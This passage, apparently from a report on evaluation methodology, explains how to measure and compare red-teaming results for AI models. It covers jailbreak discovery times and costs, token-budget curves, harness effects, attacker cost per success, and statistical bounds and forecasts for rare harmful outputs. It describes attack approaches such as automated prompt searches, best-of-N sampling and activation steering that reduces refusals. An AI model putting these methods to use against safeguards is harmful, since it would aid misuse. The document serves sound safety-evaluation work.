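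An attacker with fixed weights can still improve during a test if it remembers what worked, which makes later goals look easier than earlier ones. Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of memory using attackers that started with an empty library of strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, attacking a copy of itself, succeeded in 9% of tasks when the library stayed empty and 39% when it could save successful strategies for later tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking the same target, succeeded in 65% and 95% of tasks, respectively.

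### Sharing goals between rounds

Evaluators who want new goals in each round can keep some of the old ones for comparison. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from one year's paper in the next. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. Statisticians call this linking, or equating when it makes scores from the two papers interchangeable.

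For red teaming, both teams would attack the shared goals on the same frozen model. Suppose team 1 reaches half of the shared goals and half of its other goals, while team 2 reaches 60% of the shared goals and 40% of a new set. Team 2's log-odds of success are 0.41 higher than team 1's on the shared goals, which is the change in effort. Its log-odds are 0.41 lower on the remaining goals even though team 2 is stronger, so the new goals must be 0.81 log-odds harder than the ones they replaced.

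If the shared goals leaked, team 2 may have practised on them, and without that practice it might have reached only 50%. In that case, team 2 is no stronger than team 1, and the new goals are only 0.41 harder. The leak would have made both team 2's strength and the new goals' difficulty look greater than they are.

Training causes the opposite error. It can't affect a frozen model, but evaluators often run the shared goals on each year's new model to see whether the rest of the test has become harder. Suppose a team reached 50% of the shared goals and 50% of the other goals last year. This year, on a new model, it reaches 30% of the shared goals and 40% of the new ones that replaced the others. The new goals would appear to be 0.44 easier in log-odds than the ones they replaced. But if the team would have reached 50% of the shared goals had the developer not trained the model on them, the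 new goals are 0.41 harder. The low score on the shared goals would also make the model look safer on other goals than it is.

Gray Swan's competition on prompt injection shows how hard it is to keep goals and attacks secret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the organisers used successful attacks to build a benchmark of 2,679 attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours. They published only some of the attacks on open-weight models, which limits public leaks, but they gave participating developers all the attack data for their own models to help make the models more robust. That is a good use of the data, but it makes those attacks a poor measure of how well the same models would resist new ones.

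Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing how results changed on each shared goal. If most changed by similar amounts and one jumped from 10% to 90%, that goal has probably leaked and should not count in the link. Keeping some shared goals sealed until the next round provides another check. Neither precaution helps much if all the shared goals have leaked, because their results may then change together and look like a real change in effort.

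### Fixing the outcome and measuring the effort

Evaluators can choose an outcome and report how much effort it took to reach, instead of giving every team the same budget and comparing success rates. This avoids the problem that success rates can't rise above 100%. Teams may reach the outcome every time with two models, but need minutes for one and a whole day for the other.

The AI Security Institute reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, and later reports add a figure for GPT-5.5.

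| Target | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, for a comparison of request types | Non-biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| The same model | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, in 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |

The experts broke the earlier of the first two models with a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. The 40-fold increase in time therefore probably reflects a real improvement in safeguards, though the size of that improvement is very uncertain. If each time comes from a single search, and success was equally likely at any moment, the times for two equally hard models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20.

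The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 are hard to compare with the earlier results. That time suggests no progress compared with the seven hours for biology, but a lot of progress compared with the ten minutes for non-biological requests. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak had to work on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, which was a different goal from those in the earlier tests. AISI's team may also have become faster at finding jailbreaks.

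An attack can take a long time to develop because the safeguards are strong or because the experts are slow. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, and a better expert might have needed less. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks produced another 385. Capability tests have the same problem. On a set of cyber tasks, AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to get the same model to a 25% success rate.

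Expert hours also leave out work done by machines. The Indian Express reports that AISI's experts used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. A faster computer could shorten such a search without any improvement in the experts' skill. FAR.AI instead reports cost, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

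The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, so FAR.AI put the cost of breaking them at more than $14,200. That lower limit applies only to this kind of search, which combined publicly documented techniques, and someone with a better method might succeed for less. Because FAR.AI ran the same search on all four models, the results are good evidence that these two are harder to break in that way. Averaging $14,200 with the other prices, as if the search had succeeded at that cost, would understate the difference.

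Retesting a frozen model can also help separate changes in effort from changes in difficulty. Suppose a team needed 7 hours to break model A in 2025. In 2026, new experts break the frozen A in 3.5 hours and its successor B in 6. B took less time than A originally did, but the new experts broke A twice as fast as the old team, so the old team would have needed about 12 hours for B. This comparison only works if the new experts don't know the original jailbreak. If they used it to break A in ten minutes, the same calculation would put B at over 250 hours.

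## Raising the budget and reading the curve

Evaluators can compare two teams by having both test the same frozen model. A single team can test its own search by raising its budget, with the model, tasks and judge unchanged, and seeing whether the success rate rises. If it does, the earlier budget was too small to find everything the team's method could find. If it doesn't, either the model or the method has reached its limit.

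A budget curve plots measured success against the tokens, attempts, hours or money spent. Evaluators can draw the whole curve from one set of runs by giving every run the largest budget they can provide and recording how much it had used when it first succeeded. Suppose 100 runs each get 10 million tokens, 30 succeed within the first million, and 12 more succeed later. The curve passes through 30% at one million tokens and 42% at ten million. This method assumes the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may not hold if it has information about its limit.

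### The slope at the end of the curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how quickly success was still rising when their tests at AISI ended. If y(t) is the percentage score within t tokens, and the cap is the largest budget tested, the slope at the cap is

[y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log10(2) (about 0.30) gives the slope, which is the gain per tenfold increase in budget. By the researchers' convention, a slope below one percentage point counts as weak remaining growth.

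Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 42% within 10 million. The slope is 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the score would reach about 49% at 100 million tokens. If the score had instead risen from 41.8% to 42%, the slope would be about 0.7, and the curve would count as nearly flat.

The convention is sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success adds 0.2 percentage points. A single success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of about 0.7, and two give 1.3, so one run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. Even if no run succeeds that late, the true gain from the last doubling could be as high as 0.6 points (with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent), which is a slope of about 2. With 12 tasks and five runs of each, one late success gives a slope of 5.5.

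### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, one with ten models and one with five, which brought the total to 12 models. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

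A run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When its history grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary, a technique called compaction. It could submit up to 999 answers. Depending on the condition, it received either feedback on each answer (a score on the medical benchmark, correct or incorrect on the others) or only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The cyber tests used only the feedback condition.

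The table compares scores at the usual published budget with scores at the cap, averaged over the six models and both conditions. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest. The last column gives the average gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
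| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the cap was only about a third higher than the usual budget. Success was rising almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still above the one-point threshold at the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

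AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, because the usual budgets for those benchmarks can already be well above 1 million tokens. A tester who used a much smaller budget could still miss a lot of a model's capability.

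The two large averages are uncertain. Gains varied widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, and because all of them were public, newer models may have seen some in training.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing the model to resubmit answers added 25 points with feedback on whether they were right and 9 without it. Testers should choose the condition that matches the attacker they have in mind. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an exploit worked, but a novice following instructions for making a toxin may have no quick way to check them. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

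Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress. On its cyber tasks, AISI estimated the best models' time horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. These time horizons are for 80% success, not the 50% METR uses.

### Cyber tests at 50 and 100 million tokens

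The larger of the two cyber benchmarks has 71 tasks in which the model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or program. All ten models were still improving by more than one point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached the cap of 50 million. So none of those results can be treated as an upper limit on what the model could do, even with the same scaffold.

Some of this evidence comes from a study that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026, so the two studies are not independent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

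The larger budget was affordable. An average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each similar gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens takes 25 times as many extra tokens as going from 1 million to 2 million.

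AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It also notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, had an even larger budget, up to 100 million tokens per run. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Five models attempted it five times each. None completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have produced a null result even for models that could complete it with more.

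At 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest), had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off with a high average score. These classifications are also sensitive to small changes, since one more step in one late run would have raised a model's slope by about 2 points.

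The length of a task gives some idea of the token budget it needs. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the tokens required rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week's work would take billions. A cap of 2 million tokens would therefore test a 20-hour attack poorly. The estimate is less reliable for tasks that no model has solved, since these may need more tokens than the trend would predict.

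AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as the budget grows.

### Why a curve goes flat

A run ends at whichever limit it reaches first. If a model uses 20,000 tokens per turn and the scaffold stops it after 100 turns, it can't use more than 2 million tokens. A tester could then raise the token budget to 50 million and see no improvement. Time limits can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their main experiment and found that 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit, so readers often can't tell whether another limit ended runs before they could use the token budget.

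Their own experiment had a limit of this kind. To avoid endless repetition, they ended a run when an AI judge found that the model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Without feedback, over 90% of runs ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, including all runs on HealthBench. Almost no HealthBench run lasted 10 million tokens, so the flat curve shows little about what happens when a model works for that long.

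Extending a single run can also stop helping once its approach yields no new ideas. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget this way raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where extending a single run had made almost no difference, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam.

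For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if its score was above a fixed cutoff. Someone using the model would need a way to recognise the best of the ten answers. Even so, the result shows that the rest of the budget can still be useful after the curve for one long run goes flat.

Starting again is not always better. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget added only about 3 points. The three newest models in the main experiment did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester who sees a plateau should therefore look at how the runs ended, then try removing a limit, dividing the budget differently or changing the scaffold. If the success rate rises after any of these changes, the old method caused the plateau.

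### One model, two harnesses

Poor memory handling can make a model look much weaker than it is. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules themselves. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but models play it through a harness (also called a scaffold), and many cyber tests also use one.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and some brief notes, but it kept having to work out the game again.

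After OpenAI changed the harness to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compact the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. In the old harness, the model would have used extra tokens largely to repeat work it had already done.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it published results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which in this case preserve the hidden reasoning and compact long histories.

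| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These came from different reasoning settings, but Provider Adapter scored at least 35 points higher at every setting in the table. It was also cheaper. The most expensive Standard run cost more than twice as much as the best Provider Adapter run and scored about a third as high. Judging search effort by cost would have made the weaker search look more thorough.

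ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what a model can do with its developer's tools. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score would usually be more relevant, because an attacker may be able to use those tools too.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement over 7.8%, but 37 points of the gap in the more popular comparison came from the change of harness.

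### What a success costs an attacker

If the budget is in dollars, testers can also estimate what a success would cost an attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, and the average run cost $3.81, so the expected cost per success was $224. In another, it had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but the average run cost $40.18, so the expected cost per success was $965.

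These figures are averages, so an attacker could be lucky or unlucky. With $224, an attacker could pay for about 59 runs at the first challenge, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success if the runs are independent. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs and cost about $667.

The cost per success also depends on how long testers let a failing run continue. The table shows 100 invented runs under four spending limits. For simplicity, each successful run succeeds just as it reaches one of the limits, and then stops.

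| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 8 | $497 | $62 |
| $10 | 12 | $957 | $80 |
| $50 | 16 | $4,477 | $280 |

As the budget for each run increases, the cost per success falls and then rises, because almost nothing succeeds on a very low budget and most of a very high one goes on runs that were never going to succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult cyber tasks, and suggest that evaluators look for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

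That budget is a good guide to what an efficient attacker would pay, but testers who stop there can miss capabilities. In the example, a tester who stopped at $5 per run would miss half of the successes. If those successes came from the hardest tasks, the tester might wrongly report that the model can't do those tasks.

Testers can also overestimate the cost of an attack by letting failing runs continue too long. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average for all runs was $40.18 because failed runs continued until they reached the limit. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would have paid at most about $240 per success instead of $965.

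Irregular considers attacks that cost $100 or even $1,000 affordable for criminals who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. A 1.7% success rate offers little protection against them. But for a state trying to break into one closely guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, the success rate for the first few attempts is still the better guide.

The comparison with an attacker's budget needs a margin for error. Attackers may have better tools than the testers, or may be unable to reproduce the testers' set-up. Live defences can raise the cost of an attack, while falling model prices lower it. Irregular therefore suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars, so readers can update the cost later.

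If no run succeeds, the formula gives no answer, and the testers need to report how much they spent. Irregular notes that a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. Even moderate spending may not rule out a cheap attack. If 100 independent runs at $4 each all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, a success would cost about $135 on average, roughly a third of what the testers spent.

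### Deciding when to stop repeating a test

Larger budgets make every run more expensive, so testers also need to decide how many runs are enough. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that can determine this number during an evaluation. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the tool, and Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the statistical details.

As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, which is a range that probably contains the model's success rate, given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. It can stop repeating a single task when the result is clear, or stop testing a whole group of tasks. It uses two rules:

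- The precision rule stops the test when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.
- The stabilisation rule stops the test when more data has almost ceased to narrow the interval.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. He carried out all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them, and stopping early made no meaningful difference to the scores when he pooled the settings.

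Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, since a short series of failures can look like a precise estimate of zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target width. With a target of 5 percentage points, the interval must therefore be narrower than 1 percentage point.

Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data in which 0.65% of runs succeeded. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, optstop continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. The simulation applied the safeguard to any estimated rate below 10%, rather than the default of below 1%, so it doesn't show that the default would have worked as well. The nine settings with real models didn't test the safeguard, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%.

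A precise estimate can still come from a poor search. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If the testers set the cap at 2 million, optstop will produce a narrow interval around 5%, and more repeats at that cap won't reveal the 30%. A harness that throws away the model's reasoning would cause the same problem. Pilditch describes the chosen interval width as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy.

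Optstop can still help testers search harder if they reinvest the savings. In the three settings with pass-or-fail scoring, it would have skipped between 59% and 84% of the runs. If testers can skip 80%, they can give each remaining run five times the budget for the same total cost, or spend the savings trying the tasks with a different scaffold.

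## Estimating what the search has missed

A team may raise its budget, change its scaffold and still record no successes. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be too low to have produced a success yet. If the attempts are independent and the judge misses no successes, the team can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

### What zero successes rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

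(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 attempts, it gives 0.58%. The exact equation gives the 0.57% that Kaur reports, or about one success in 174 attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
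|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | About 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 3 |

Halving the bound takes twice as many attempts, so a small test provides little evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would answer 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

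The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

### When the prompts are related

Because prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, Kaur applies a standard correction called the design effect:

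design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts are therefore equivalent to about 520 / 1.9 = 274 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur warns that this division is only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from family to family, gives an upper bound of about 0.82% for the same numbers. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the test would contain only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

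Testers who find no successes can't estimate the correlation from their own results, because every result is the same. They have to estimate it from an earlier test or from results on easier goals or, to be safe, assume a high value.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which said that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number could be from 4 to 20.

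### How much a failed search should change a belief

An upper bound on the success rate does not tell a developer how likely the model is to be dangerous. Kaur's preprint, from July 2026, approaches that question by asking how often the same search would fail on an unsafe model and on an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the search's chance of success on an unsafe model and q₀ its chance on an acceptable one. If n independent searches all fail, the likelihood ratio is

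[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The table starts from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |

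A search might have a q₀ of 0.85 because its judge is lenient or because almost any model would meet some of its goals. Five failed campaigns with that q₀ are slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign with a q₀ of 0.1.

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The developer should then release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, three failed campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would be enough. Kaur calculates that meeting this standard with single prompts would take 915 harmless answers to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

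The same reasoning can favour a model even when the test finds a harmful answer. 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers if the harm rate is 1% and about three if it is 0.5%, so finding exactly one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. This reasoning is sensible for frequent, minor harms, but if the model must not have a capability at all, one confirmed success is enough to show that the model has it.

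Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial because its attempts depend on one another. An expert who starts with the wrong idea may make 100 attempts that all fail for the same reason. Treating those attempts as independent would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate per attempt. Counting the campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on its chance of success, since a campaign that works 95% of the time fails one time in 20. Five failed campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. The campaigns themselves may not be independent if the same team trained all the experts.

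The preprint has some weaknesses. Kaur is its only author and works for APIsec, a security vendor, and the campaign success rates are illustrative, not measured. The caption of the table comparing the procedures also wrongly puts two of them two orders of magnitude apart in the evidence a failure provides. The table gives 3.17 bits for one campaign with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.92 bits for five campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.85, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. These totals are almost equal, and the difference per campaign is only about fivefold. The caption error does not affect the formula, which is ordinary probability theory.

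To use the formula, testers need to measure q₁ on a model known to have the capability. Measuring q₀ is harder, because it requires a model they know is acceptable. If they are unsure, Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q₀, which makes a failed search weaker evidence.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The rule of three treats all failures alike, although some may have come much closer to success than others. One query might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and another once in a billion, but both would probably fail in ten tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast results over many more queries.

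They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer can often calculate this for a particular harmful output from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, even if the model never produces that output in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−B)

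To estimate A and B, they transform the probabilities so that this curve becomes a straight line, then fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the harmful output, even though a test of 1,000 queries might well have produced no harmful output.

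Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

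Because the forecast relies on ten queries, a different result for one of them can change it a lot. In the invented example, if the second probability had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been roughly fifty times lower, at about 0.03% instead of 1.7%.

The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal would violate that assumption, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. They checked forecasts over increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go well beyond their evidence. Most of their tests measured the probability of one wording, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5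 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted, three times out of four, when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

### Forecasting how many goals repeated attempts will reach

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in "best-of-N" attacks, in which an attacker makes N attempts at a goal and needs only one success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, recount that a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues fitted the share of goals reached, which is the break rate, with

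−log(break rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Feng and colleagues explain why such a curve might appear. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the break rate is then approximately

1 − c × N^(−α)

where c and α depend on the shape of the distribution. If 60% of goals fall within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% within 1,000 and 90% within 10,000.

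They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the break rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25). The largest error was about six points, when they predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. A simpler method had an average error of 12 points, because it treated any request without a success in the first 100 attempts as impossible to break.

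The formula assumes the opposite, that the attacker will eventually achieve every goal. If the remaining 40% of goals in the example were impossible, the break rate would stay at 60% however many attempts the attacker made. A good fit at 1,000 attempts does not show which goals the attacker would still not have achieved after a million. The method also can't be used when every attempt has failed, because fitting the formula requires some successes.

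### Making rare failures easier to sample

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives a rare harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect its answers, and calculate how likely the original model would have been to give each one. Harmful answers that the original would rarely give count for correspondingly less in the estimate.

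For example, suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. If the testers sampled the altered model 500 times, they would get about 250 harmful answers. If they sampled the original 500 times instead, they would have a 95% chance of finding none.

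Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request on five small open-weight models. The estimates were generally similar to the sampling results and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many harmful responses. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 random samples was harmful. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

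Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The lower figure is too small to confirm with 10,000 samples, but a difference this large suggests that even a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor predictor for another.

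Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so paraphrases of most requests probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the results of new requests would be a harder test. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. A long cyberattack by an agent would be much harder to sample this way.

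*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages and needs access only to a model's answers. For example, it might find the most severe 10% of responses, generate new prompts whose responses are at least that severe, then take the top 10% of those and repeat. If it does this three times and 20% of the last group crosses the target threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

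Eshra and colleagues used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They were looking for very long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power, not for dangerous capabilities. The method needs a scale of severity, because a pass or fail result does not show which failures came closest to passing. In a cyber test, the number of completed steps might serve as that scale.

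The estimated probabilities are for artificial prompts generated with the help of another model, and using a different model changes the estimates. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as the frequency of the behaviour in real use. They also note that OpenAI's method of simulating real use, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), becomes less informative as behaviours get rarer.

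### Estimating how many weaknesses remain undiscovered

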